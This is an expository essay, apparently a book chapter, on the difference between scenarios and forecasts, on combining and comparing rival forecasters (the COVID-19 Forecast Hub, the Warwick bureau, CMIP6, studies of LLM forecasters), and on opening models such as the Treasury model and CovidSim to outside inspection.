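Climate researchers created the most lasting confusion between a scenario and a forecast. Around 2011, modelers adopted four standard paths for greenhouse gases so that research groups could compare results. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after its forcing of 8.5 watts per square meter in 2100. It combines rapid population growth, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy, and leads to warming of about 4 to 5°C by the end of the century. Its designers attached no probability to it.

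Researchers had good reasons to use such a high path. Strong warming stands out from natural variation, which makes it easier to see how a model's rainfall or ice responds. But many scientific papers and official assessments called RCP8.5 "business as usual". A city planner who reads that a harbor will flood under business as usual will reasonably take this as a forecast of what will happen unless the world changes course.

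In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in the journal *Nature* that it was misleading to label the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual". Reaching RCP8.5 would take about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, while cheaper clean energy and existing policies pointed to warming of about 3°C. Later that year, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario as a useful guide up to the middle of the century. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it.

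The match that Schwalm and colleagues found is weak evidence about 2100, because the standard paths hardly differ in their first 15 years. Their better argument is that warming could release more carbon from soils and forests than modelers expect, which would make concentrations high even if human emissions were not. This is a good reason to keep studying a very hot world, but it doesn't make that world the most likely one. Hausfather and Peters had not asked researchers to stop studying it.

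The mislabeling gave opponents of climate policy an easy target. In May 2025, President Trump signed an order on scientific standards that used federal agencies' reliance on RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. Climate scientists had already made largely the same criticism of the scenario. But people had mislabeled one set of emissions assumptions, which doesn't discredit the physics that had done well in the comparison of past projections with later temperatures.

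One remedy is to separate the two questions. Researchers can report what happens to the harbor at 2, 3 and 4°C of warming, which is a projection. Someone else can then estimate how likely each amount of warming is and, as emissions change, revise that estimate without rerunning the harbor study.

### Wording a request to an AI forecaster

An AI system can give a ministry both a forecast and scenarios within minutes, so the ministry doesn't have to choose, but it does have to ask for both. Suppose a health ministry is worried about a new variant, and an AI system would give the following answers if asked. The figures are invented.

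| The variant turns out to be | Chance | Chance that hospitals overflow under present rules | Chance with new restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| Moderate | 35% | 30% | 10% |
| Severe | 15% | 90% | 50% |
| Overall | 100% | 26.5% | 11.5% |

The overall figures are weighted averages, as in the blockade example. The ministry learns that hospitals have a 90% chance of overflowing if it asks for a reasonable worst case, but a 5% chance if it asks about the most likely case. Both answers are consistent with the same beliefs, and either could lead to a bad decision.

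The request should therefore start by asking for the probability of a precisely defined event, such as "more than 3,000 Covid admissions in England on any day before April 1". For a quantity such as the peak number of admissions, the ministry should ask for a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. If it also wants scenarios, it should ask for a probability for each one and for "none of these", adding up to 100%. This would have exposed the lack of mild scenarios in December 2021.

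The ministry should also set the *assumptions*, above all about what the government itself will do. If the question is simply how many people will die, a system's forecast may be low because it assumes that ministers will impose restrictions. Ministers who then see the low number may decide that restrictions are unnecessary. To avoid this, the ministry should specify the policy in the question, for example "if present rules stay in force until April 1".

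The ministry should then ask about each *policy option*, including doing nothing, on the same basis. The question should make clear that the ministry is choosing the policy, because it needs a causal forecast rather than a conditional one. In the example, the useful result is the 15-percentage-point difference between the two columns, although AI systems are less reliable at forecasting such effects.

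Edmunds's experience suggests that officials should also explain their aims and ask for options they haven't listed, even those that seem politically impossible. Hallett recommends that advisers offer a menu of options, state how confident they are and explain what causes the uncertainty. Ministries can ask an AI system for all of this, but they should be careful with very detailed requests. Human modelers complained when officials asked for more detail than the evidence could support, whereas an AI system may simply produce a figure for each of twelve combinations of dates and restrictions. The request should therefore tell it to point out differences too small to be meaningful.

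Finally, the ministry should ask *what would change the answer*, which in the example is the variant's severity. The chance of hospitals overflowing under present rules would fall from 26.5% to about 15% if hospital data ruled out a severe variant, and rise to 90% if they confirmed one. The ministry would then know to collect those data first, and could ask how much the epidemic would grow while it waited for them.

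## Comparing rival forecasters

A ministry that has worded its question well can put it to more than one forecaster. If the answers differ, officials can ask which assumption or evidence explains the difference. Agreement usually reassures officials, but they should first ask whether the forecasters could have gone wrong in different ways.

### What a second forecaster adds

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that N forecasters are equally good. The error of each has variance σ², which is its average squared size after subtracting any constant lean in one direction. The errors of any two forecasters have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Squaring the average error produces N squares worth σ² each and N(N − 1) products of two forecasters' errors worth rσ² each, all divided by N². This simplifies to

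variance of the average = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/N]

More forecasters shrink only the second term. The table shows how much of a single forecaster's variance remains.

| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% | 80% |

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1/0.82 ≈ 1.2 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this "effective number" to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who needed it in the 1960s because people in the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers.

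The formula ignores any bias the forecasters share. If all ten forecasts of deaths are 20% too low, their average is too. The formula also assumes that the forecasters are equally skilled. Suppose a ministry averages its best forecaster's predictions with those of a second forecaster whose typical error is 20% larger. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the error variance is 27% lower than the best forecaster's alone. If the correlation is 0.8, it is 9% higher, and the ministry would have done better to ignore the second forecaster.

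### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) opened the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect rival forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. By May 2022 it held forecasts from more than 90 teams and 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams could use any data and code. The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every way policy and behavior might change, but in practice most teams assumed a particular course. Each week the Hub combined the submissions into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC published.

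*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021, with a baseline that repeated the last week's deaths and put a range around them. On a score that penalizes both wide ranges and missed outcomes, an ensemble combining dozens of models had 39% less error than the baseline. The best single model had 37% less, so the ensemble barely improved on it.

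But nobody knew in April 2020 which model would be best. On the same score, the worst model's error was more than three times the baseline's. The ensemble was the only model to beat the baseline in every state and territory, and it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, although it produced the best forecast less often than any other model. That makes it a good choice for a health agency, which has to choose before the results are in.

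Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, asked why the ensemble was only slightly better than the best model. The ensemble's forecasts of deaths missed by 34% less on average than the baseline's. If 28 unbiased models had independent errors and were each only 5% better than the baseline, their average would have been about 82% better, because averaging 28 independent forecasts divides the typical error by √28 ≈ 5.3, and 0.95/5.3 ≈ 0.18. Dudley and Eisenberg put the improvement at about 97% because they divided the error by 28 (0.95/28 ≈ 0.03), but averaging divides only the variance by 28.

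The shortfall is still large, and correlated errors could account for most of it. Dudley and Eisenberg found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of the Hub's models. The median model's error was 0.87 times the baseline's, so the formula gives 0.87 × √(0.6 + 0.4/28) ≈ 0.68 for the ensemble, close to the actual figure of 0.66. The match is partly luck, since the correlation comes from forecasts of cases rather than deaths, and the 28 models include the baseline and the ensemble.

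When Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the models into four groups, the correlation within groups averaged 0.91. Most teams had applied similar methods to the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. They also had little reason to differ, because the Hub ranked each model on its own accuracy. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest also publishing how much each model improves the ensemble, which would reward a team for finding new data even if its own forecasts were slightly worse.

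The Hub's forecasts of cases did much worse than its forecasts of deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. Ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half when cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. Teams could use rising cases to predict deaths a few weeks later, but they had no equally clear early sign of rising cases. They missed the same turning points, so averaging their forecasts couldn't correct the error.

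The CDC trusted the ensemble enough to use it in official communications. In December 2021, after its own checks showed repeated failures, it stopped posting the case forecasts, but it didn't let that decision affect its confidence in the ensemble's other forecasts. The CDC could make this technical judgment about accuracy because the Hub had stored every forecast in a common format from the start.

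### The Warwick Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau

Before the Hub compared finished forecasts, Britain had paid a group of economists to compare the models behind economic forecasts, which can reveal why forecasters disagree. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public research funder, set up the Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau at the University of Warwick in September 1983. The university's *More about the ESRC Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau* describes the Bureau's purpose as making models of the British economy more accessible and better understood, alongside doing its own comparative research.

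The Bureau had unusual access to other teams' models. The research council, the Treasury and the Bank of England jointly funded several modeling teams on condition that they deposit up-to-date versions of their models and data at Warwick. The Bureau's contract also covered the Treasury's model, but the Bank deposited its model only occasionally and by choice. Staff could feed the same change, such as a rise in government spending, into several models and compare the results. They published annual reviews of the models' properties and forecasting records, and wrote a simple program that let students try out the results.

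Running the models side by side helped the Bureau trace disagreements about policy to particular equations, notably those for the exchange rate. Its director, Kenneth Wallis, and his colleague John Whitley also separated the contributions of the model, outside assumptions, and the forecasters' own adjustments to forecasts from 1984 to 1988. They found that the adjustments generally made the forecasts more accurate, which a comparison of the models alone would not have shown.

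The Bureau depended on four-year grants that shrank, and the funders discontinued the program in 1999. The research council then started a new program on the changing economy. The Bureau closed on September 30, though the University of Warwick's *ESRC Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau* notes that the Bank of England kept the annual seminar going for two more years. While the Bureau operated, economists disputed one another's models, mostly on technical grounds. The arrangement had an obvious weakness, because the Bureau compared models that belonged to two of its three funders.

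An agency could copy the Bureau's method with AI forecasters. If one system puts the chance of a recession at 20% and another at 45%, officials can run both again with the same assumed path for oil prices and interest rates. If the gap closes, it came from different assumptions about those inputs. Otherwise it has another source, perhaps different assumptions about how the economy works, and consulting a third system might not resolve it.

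### Climate models that run too hot

In climate science, the raw average of many models can mislead. The latest completed generation of models, CMIP6, supplied projections for the IPCC's 2021 assessment. Scientists compare such models by their climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. It ranged from about 1.8 to 5.6°C across CMIP6, compared with about 2.1 to 4.7°C in the previous generation. The range widened mainly because low clouds outside the tropics thinned more in the hottest models as the world warmed, and so reflected less sunlight.

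Several other kinds of evidence counted against the highest values. Some hot models simulated faster warming over recent decades than actually occurred, and at least one simulated a last ice age far colder than geological evidence suggests. The models also weren't independent, because research centers borrow parts of one another's code. A doubtful treatment of clouds can therefore appear in several models and count several times in the average.

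The IPCC therefore stopped using the spread of the models as its measure of uncertainty. It estimated sensitivity from the temperature record, ancient climates and the physics of individual processes such as cloud formation. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. To project future temperatures, it combined results from the models, giving more weight to those that had reproduced recent warming, with results from a much simpler climate model set to match the estimated sensitivity.

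This was better than a vote among models because some of the evidence used to judge them came from outside them, but the IPCC still had to decide which evidence to believe. The hot models look more accurate under the new grading method that Aris described. If that method is right, the IPCC adjusted in the wrong direction. Scientists still disagree about this. The question is also politicized, since opponents of climate policy cite the hot models as proof that all models exaggerate, although climate scientists identified the problem themselves.

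Researchers who study floods or harvests often kept using the plain average of every available model, a practice Zeke Hausfather and several colleagues warned about in *Nature* in 2022. The average is easy to calculate and looks neutral, but it gives a model with known faults the same weight as any other.

### Reporting a judgment as well as a model's output

The philosopher James Nguyen argues that epidemic modelers should have told ministers what they themselves expected to happen, as the IPCC does. A model's output is strictly a fact about the model. To learn about the real world from it, people need something like the key to a map, which shows what the features stand for and how precise they are. Modelers learn how to read the output in training, but ministers don't, and they can't work out for themselves how far to trust a figure.

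Nguyen's main example is Imperial's Report 9. Its simulation left out care homes and essential workers who had to keep meeting people, and the report didn't estimate how much such gaps affected its figures. It did vary R0 and the fatality rate, but this shows only how the output changes if the model is otherwise right. SPI-M-O drew on three other models with different structures to reach its consensus that week, and expressed the result in words such as "very unlikely". Nguyen considers this an improvement, but the committee didn't explain how it had weighed the four models.

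In the IPCC's 2013 assessment, 90% of the model results for warming by late this century under the RCP8.5 scenario fell between 2.6 and 4.8°C. The IPCC knew that the models shared simplifications and biases, so it put the probability that real-world warming would fall in that range at at least 66%, rather than 90%. It also stated how confident it was in the evidence, which is different from how probable the outcome is.

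Nobody can rerun an expert's decision to turn 90% into 66% the way anyone with the code can rerun a model. The expert might raise the figures out of anxiety or lower them out of dislike for lockdowns. Nguyen replies that modelers also make personal choices when they build a model, and that these are harder to see. If experts publish their reasons for an adjustment, others can at least dispute them. He adds that a varied team that has to agree on an adjustment is less likely to follow one member's values.

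He is right that ignoring a known flaw doesn't make advice objective. His argument is weaker on whether the adjustments improve accuracy, which has to be tested against evidence. The evidence from economics is encouraging. Wallis and Whitley found that judgment usually helped, and the Bank of England's published forecasts were more accurate than its unadjusted COMPASS model on growth and wages, though not on inflation a year ahead. Epidemic modelers had no comparable record in March 2020. Publishing the raw output alongside the adjusted figure is the best protection, because others can later score both.

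The same practice would suit an AI forecaster that uses a formal model as a tool. The agency can ask for the model's result, the system's own probability and the reason for any difference. The stated reason may not be the real one, but the agency can still compare both numbers with outcomes over time to see whether the system's adjustments help.

### Correlated errors among AI forecasters

An agency can now ask five AI systems the same question for a few dollars. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested how much the extra answers add by putting 568 resolved questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models come from three companies and are now well behind the leading ones. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical among human forecasters. By the variance formula, the three models were worth about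 1.2 independent forecasters.

That comparison overstates the problem, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Luck in the outcome then counts as an error that all the models share. Suppose every question is a fair coin toss, and two forecasters' estimates scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors and each forecaster's own scatter adds 0.0225, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.2725 ≈ 0.92 even though the forecasters share no mistakes.

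In Spiro's results, all three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Luck doesn't easily explain this shared error, and averaging the models' forecasts wouldn't remove it. Human forecasters on Metaculus had shown a similar pattern of bias across five subject areas before ChatGPT's release, and the models may have learned it from what people write. Five subject areas are too few to establish this, but the similarity is a reason not to assume that a human panel is a fully independent check on an AI system.

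In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of luck by comparing models' forecasts with one another. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among these models. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other could replace it.

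The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, and gave no margins of error. They also work for Mantic, which sells forecasts and benefits if specially trained models look valuable. Their measure is still useful to buyers, because an agency that already has one system should ask how much combining it with a second would improve the forecast, which the second system's leaderboard rank doesn't show.

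Better models may not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites earlier research which found that more capable language models made more correlated errors. Some convergence is harmless, because forecasts become more alike as they get closer to the truth. Convergence is dangerous when forecasters read the same articles or copy the same market price, then treat their agreement as confirmation.

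### Restoring diversity

One remedy is to use past results to choose which models to combine and how to weight them. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of weaker models that could together match the strongest model on ForecastBench. They learned the weights from separate questions, and in 11 of 16 groups of models, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs, so some of these successes may be luck. An agency would also have to pick the right pair in advance. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

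In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) shows that a plain average of forecasts can do worse than always answering 50%. Fifteen language models without access to search answered 94 questions that resolved after their training data ended. Their average had a Brier score of 0.313, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% (lower is better). Weights learned from 160 earlier questions brought the score down to 0.241, only slightly better than 0.25. These weights favored models with unusual errors over accurate ones, and nine of the fifteen were negative, so a high probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Such weights can work while a model's faults stay the same, but an update to the model could make them useless.

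Combining a very good forecaster with weaker ones can also make the forecasts less accurate. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), human experts and 20 language models ranked new business ventures before anyone knew how the ventures would do. The best model alone beat every combination, including that model paired with the best human. As in the earlier example of a forecaster with a 20% larger error, a weaker partner helps only if its mistakes differ enough from the stronger forecaster's.

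A second approach is to give forecasters different evidence so that they differ. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) used three copies of one small model. All three received the most relevant half of the articles on a question, and the researchers distributed the rest so that each copy had some that the others lacked. The copies made forecasts, read one another's reasons and forecast again. On 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, this method's Brier score was 12–18% better than the strongest alternatives' scores. Most of the benefit from discussion disappeared when every copy read all the articles.

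Under simplified assumptions, splitting the evidence this way reduces the correlation between errors from 1 to 0.5. According to the variance formula, averaging three forecasters then leaves 67% of the error variance instead of all of it. But each copy starts with less information, so the copies have to share their reasons as well as their forecasts. The test was also a backtest, so the gain still has to be confirmed on live questions.

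Discussion does little to improve forecasts from copies of an AI model that have the same information. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which discussion made mixed groups of AI models more accurate but not groups of identical ones. An agency assembling a panel should therefore vary the underlying models and the evidence, and collect each forecast before showing any system the others. It could also include a conventional economic or epidemic model, which will at least make different mistakes from a language model that draws on news reports.

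### Telling the informed from the uninformed

Comparing forecasters can also help expose one who knows nothing, which is hard to do by testing that forecaster alone. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a tester can identify that forecaster with high probability, unless the other's forecasts are also close to the truth. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) summarizes the main theorems on such tests.

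The test multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, then compares the two products. Suppose it rains at random on 30% of days, and each day the informed forecaster says 30% and the other says 50%. Each dry day multiplies the ratio of the informed forecaster's product to the other's by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each wet day divides it by 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67. After 70 dry days and 30 wet ones, the informed forecaster's product is about 3,700 times larger. The other forecaster can avoid falling far behind only by staying near 30%, and then its forecasts do little harm.

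But the tester has to know that one of the two forecasters is informed. If neither is, the test will still tend to produce a winner. Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2009 that two uninformed forecasters, working separately, can both pass a comparative test even with unlimited data. An AI system that beats its rivals in a contest may therefore only be the best of a bad group, so the agency still needs to compare it with a simple benchmark such as the base rate.

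Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that uninformed forecasters would refuse to sign. It pays each forecaster the rival's Brier score minus its own, plus a small bonus. A forecaster who knows the true probability can expect at least the bonus, whatever the rival does. Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks the true probability could be either 20% or 80%. Its safest answer is 50%. If the rival knows the truth, the forecaster's expected loss before the bonus is 0.3² = 0.09, so with a bonus of 0.05 it expects to lose 0.04. Choosing answers at random would only increase its worst-case expected loss. The contract works even for a single event, because it relies on forecasters' decisions to sign rather than on a long record.

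The argument assumes that uninformed forecasters judge the contract by its worst case and think the rival may be informed. A vendor would still sign if it wrongly believed its system was excellent, or if it was willing to gamble that its rival was no better. The bonus must also be small enough given the forecaster's uncertainty, so the agency needs some idea of which probabilities an uninformed forecaster would find plausible.

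The contract fails if two forecasters always give the same answer, because their scores cancel and both collect the bonus every time, whether or not they know anything. Two AI vendors could do this without colluding if both resell the same language model with similar instructions, so an agency should make them disclose the underlying model before it pays them to compete.

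## Opening the model to outside inspection

If two forecasts still differ after a ministry has matched their assumptions, somebody has to look inside the models. Ministers can rarely do this themselves, so they rely on outsiders, who need real access and must know what to look for. Officials also need to know what the inspectors checked, because a model can pass one kind of inspection and fail another.

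### The Treasury model and the Industry Act

In the early 1970s, hardly anyone outside Britain's Treasury could use its model of the economy. Lord Bowden complained in the House of Lords that for years the Treasury had refused to share the information behind its forecasts, even with other ministries, according to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament.

Jeremy Bray, a Labour MP, led the campaign to open the model. Hansard records that in February 1975 he asked the government to put the manual in the House of Commons library, and a minister replied that it had been there since December. But the manual only described the model, and Bray wanted outsiders to be able to run it.

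His chance came with the Industry Bill, which would let the Labour government require manufacturers to disclose their plans to ministers and trade unions. MPs added a schedule that required disclosure from the Treasury too. Conservatives in the Lords later defended it as the government's side of a bargain with industry. On July 2, 1975, ministers tried to delete the schedule and lost by 230 votes to 147. The division list in Hansard shows that Bray voted against his own government, alongside left-wing Labour MPs and the Conservatives Geoffrey Howe and Nigel Lawson.

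Under *Industry Act 1975, Schedule 5* (1975), the Treasury had to:

- keep a model on a computer that could forecast growth, unemployment, the balance of payments, prices and earnings, quarter by quarter;
- let members of the public run it on their own assumptions, for a reasonable fee;
- publish forecasts at least twice a year, with a margin of error where possible;
- publish from time to time an analysis of the errors that would have remained if its assumptions had been correct.

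The last duty is to distinguish a model's faults from assumptions that turned out to be wrong, as Hausfather and colleagues later did for climate projections and the Bank of England did for the inflation surge.

In November 1975, an MP asked of the Treasury's model, "Of what use is this weapon?" and wanted to know whether MPs could look at it, according to Hansard. The Treasury arranged access through commercial computer bureaus, which rented out time on their machines. It announced the licenses on October 20, 1976, and at least one bureau was offering the model by mid-November (Hansard, 1976). Universities, MPs and other non-commercial users paid the Treasury a reduced royalty, but MPs got no special facilities.

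By the autumn of 1979, Howe was in charge of the Treasury and asked his officials how he might repeal the schedule he had voted to keep. They replied in a confidential memo, HM Treasury's *Industry Bill* (1979), that a friendly backbencher could propose the repeal, but they advised against trying. The "Bray requirement" had become law largely through Conservative votes, so repealing it could be very embarrassing. They also thought the requirement was "pretty loose", because the Treasury could choose some of the variables it published. Howe was already thinking of leaving government borrowing out of that month's forecast.

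The law allowed outside groups such as the ITEM Club to produce rival forecasts with the Treasury's own model, and the Warwick Bureau to compare that model with others. The Treasury kept forecasting until June 2010, when it passed the model to the Office for Budget Responsibility.

But the Act gave outsiders only the model, not the judgments that officials added to it. The code that the OBR now puts online leaves out those judgments too. *Macroeconomic modelling* (Correa-Jimenez, Davies and Siddique, 2024), a review based partly on interviews with modelers, found that forecasting can still be a "black box" even to experts who don't run the models. It suggests that British institutions each produce a standard forecast, perhaps once a year, from the same data and over the same period. Outsiders could then see which disagreements came from the models and judgments rather than the data.

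People disputed the Treasury's forecasts both before and after the Act. Access to them was more political, as Howe's change of mind suggests. An agency that wants outsiders to inspect its forecasts should therefore settle the terms before it has an awkward forecast to publish.

### Imperial's CovidSim code

CovidSim is the program behind Imperial College's Report 9. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson wrote on Twitter that it consisted of thousands of lines of undocumented code, which he had written more than 13 years earlier to model flu pandemics. His team cleaned it up with help from Microsoft and released it in late April, about a month after the lockdown began. Critics could therefore inspect the cleaned-up version but not the one that had produced the report.

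Researchers at the University of Edinburgh found that CovidSim could give different results from identical settings. The program simulates chance events, such as who infects whom, using random numbers generated from a "seed", and the same seed should reproduce the same epidemic. A pseudonymous software engineer argued on the website Lockdown Sceptics that this inconsistency made the model worthless, and suggested defunding all academic epidemiology. The *Daily Telegraph* quoted software executives who called the code a "buggy mess".

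The fault was real, and it makes other bugs harder to find. It matters less for the conclusions, because modelers average many runs with different seeds. The average hardly changes if the fault only adds a little more randomness, but it will be wrong if the fault consistently pushes deaths up or down, so someone had to check for that.

Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist who works on making research reproducible, reran the released code and reported at the end of May that he could reproduce Report 9's main results. Most of his figures were within 5% of the published ones. This is good evidence that the team had reported what its program produced. But Eglen used Imperial's code and inputs, so any mistake in the model's design would have appeared in his results too.

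The argument over CovidSim mixed up three questions that require different expertise. A programmer can check whether the code runs as described. A statistician can run the model many times with different values to find out whether the results depend on a few inputs. Checking whether the inputs are right requires evidence about the disease, which reading the code can't provide.

In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) examined how the program's results depend on its inputs. CovidSim takes 940 parameters, and its results were most sensitive to 19 of them. Just three accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the results: how long an infected person takes to become infectious, how long people wait before isolating, and how well social distancing works. The program could amplify uncertainty about its inputs by up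 to 300%.

Exponential growth makes this kind of magnification hard to avoid. If infections double every five days, they grow 64-fold in 30 days. If they double every four days, they grow 181-fold, so a 20% error in the doubling time nearly triples the predicted number of infections.

Edeling and colleagues also found that the simulations matched observed deaths poorly, and that the model's structure and the choice of scenario were part of the problem, along with uncertainty about the parameters. This is a more serious criticism than complaints about messy code, but it became public nearly a year after ministers had used the model. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Models Are Wrong* recommends doing this kind of analysis before publishing any result meant for policy, so that modelers find the assumptions that most affect the results before their opponents do.

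People can easily give too much weight to a coding error because it is embarrassing and anyone can understand it. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff had reported that growth falls sharply in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of GDP, and supporters of austerity cited them widely. In 2013, other economists found that a spreadsheet formula had left out five countries, but this explained only a small part of the error they identified. Most of it came from decisions about which years to include and how much weight to give each country, which a programmer checking the formulas would not have questioned.

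For CovidSim, the inputs that mattered most in March 2020 were the fatality rate and R0. The team published both in Report 9, so other epidemiologists could dispute them from the first day without seeing the code. Critics contested the advice on those grounds, but the fight over the code was largely politicized. Many people who attacked or defended the program had already made up their minds about lockdowns.

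### The climate emails

In November 2009, a few weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, an unidentified hacker released more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. The unit maintains one of the main records of global temperature. In the best-known email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline".

In a 1999 email made public in 2009, the climate scientist Phil Jones wrote that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline." Opponents of climate policy took this as a confession that the world wasn't warming. The decline was in some tree-ring data, which scientists use to estimate temperatures from before thermometers existed. After about 1960, those tree rings implied cooling while thermometers showed warming. For the cover of a 1999 report, Jones had replaced the tree-ring data for recent decades with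 thermometer readings without making this clear.

Several inquiries followed. A House of Commons committee focused on openness and found no reason to doubt the scientific consensus. A panel led by the geologist Lord Oxburgh read 11 of the unit's papers and interviewed its staff. It found no deliberate malpractice, but was surprised that researchers who relied so heavily on statistics had not worked more closely with statisticians. Critics objected that the university had helped choose the papers.

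The university also commissioned a longer review from Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant. His team concluded that the scientists' rigor and honesty were not in doubt, but that they had consistently failed to be open enough. The review also called the 1999 graph misleading.

Russell's team also tested the accusation that the unit had manipulated the temperature record or kept others from checking it. In less than two days, the team downloaded weather-station data from public sources, wrote its own program and got similar results. This was a stronger check than Eglen's rerun of CovidSim because it used neither the unit's code nor its selection of data. It also showed that critics could have done the same without waiting for the unit's files.

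*When All Models Are Wrong* describes how scientists refused further access to their data because the law did not require them to provide it. In 2012, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, criticized the use of freedom-of-information law to justify such refusals.

The secrecy damaged public trust in climate science. In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% at the start of 2010. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from 83% to 74%. The recession and a cold winter may explain part of the change, but trust fell mostly among people with conservative or strongly individualist views.

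Openness did not clearly win those people back. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the temperature records, built a new record with a team at Berkeley. Part of the money came from a foundation linked to the oil and chemicals billionaire Charles Koch. In 2011 Muller reported that the existing records were right. Anthony Watts, who ran a popular blog critical of climate science, had promised to accept Muller's result whatever it was, but rejected it when it came out.

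Inspection changed the mind of at least one skeptic who did the work himself, but it had less effect on people whose objections were political. An agency should open its models so that officials and undecided experts can tell serious objections from empty ones, not in the hope of converting its opponents.

The emails also mostly concerned records of past temperatures rather than forecasts, and the inquiries did not test climate projections. The evidence that the projections were broadly right comes from comparing them with later temperatures.

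### What outsiders cannot check in an AI forecaster

Checking whether the program produced the published results was the easiest part of inspecting CovidSim, but it is often the hardest part of inspecting an AI forecaster. Most companies let customers send questions to a model but don't release its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. An inspector can't confirm that the company is running the same model it ran in March, or that it hasn't changed the model's hidden instructions. Once the company retires a version, nobody outside the company can rerun that version's forecasts.

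Some developers publish their models' weights, so an agency can keep a copy and rerun it years later. That solves the problem of changing versions, but an economist can't read the weights like the equations of an economic model. The weights also don't show what data the model was trained on.

When training data is private, an inspector also can't rule out that it included the answers to a vendor's backtest, or tell whether its coverage of, say, a proposed tax mostly presents one side's arguments. Asking the system won't settle either question, since a model has no reliable record of its own training.

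Finding out which inputs matter, however, is much cheaper. An agency can remove one news article, change the oil price or reword the question, and run the forecast again for a few dollars. As with CovidSim, it has to allow for random variation. If single answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a change from 30% to 36% could easily be chance. If the agency averages 20 answers to each version, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 1.6 points, and the same change is probably real.

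Checking the inputs takes patience more than expertise. A junior official can open the sources a system cites and see whether they contain the figures attributed to them.

An agency should therefore require inspection in the purchase contract. The vendor should keep the model version, instructions, search results and answer for every run, including runs it left out of the average. Inspectors should be able to ask questions based on their own assumptions, as the Industry Act allowed, and the vendor shouldn't know which questions come from them. If a company won't release its model's weights, it can let a few approved inspectors rerun old forecasts on its computers.

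### Auditable forecast reports

Most AI forecasters explain their forecasts in prose. They list points on each side and then state a probability, so a reader can't work out how much each point counted. The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* instead records a base probability, the formula and data behind it, and a multiplier for each further piece of evidence. It then combines the base probability and the multipliers by arithmetic.

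The multipliers apply to the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a ministry asks for the chance of a recession. The base probability is 20%, so the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The system doubles them because oil prices have jumped, and multiplies them by 1.5 because inflation is rising:

0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75 ≈ 43%.

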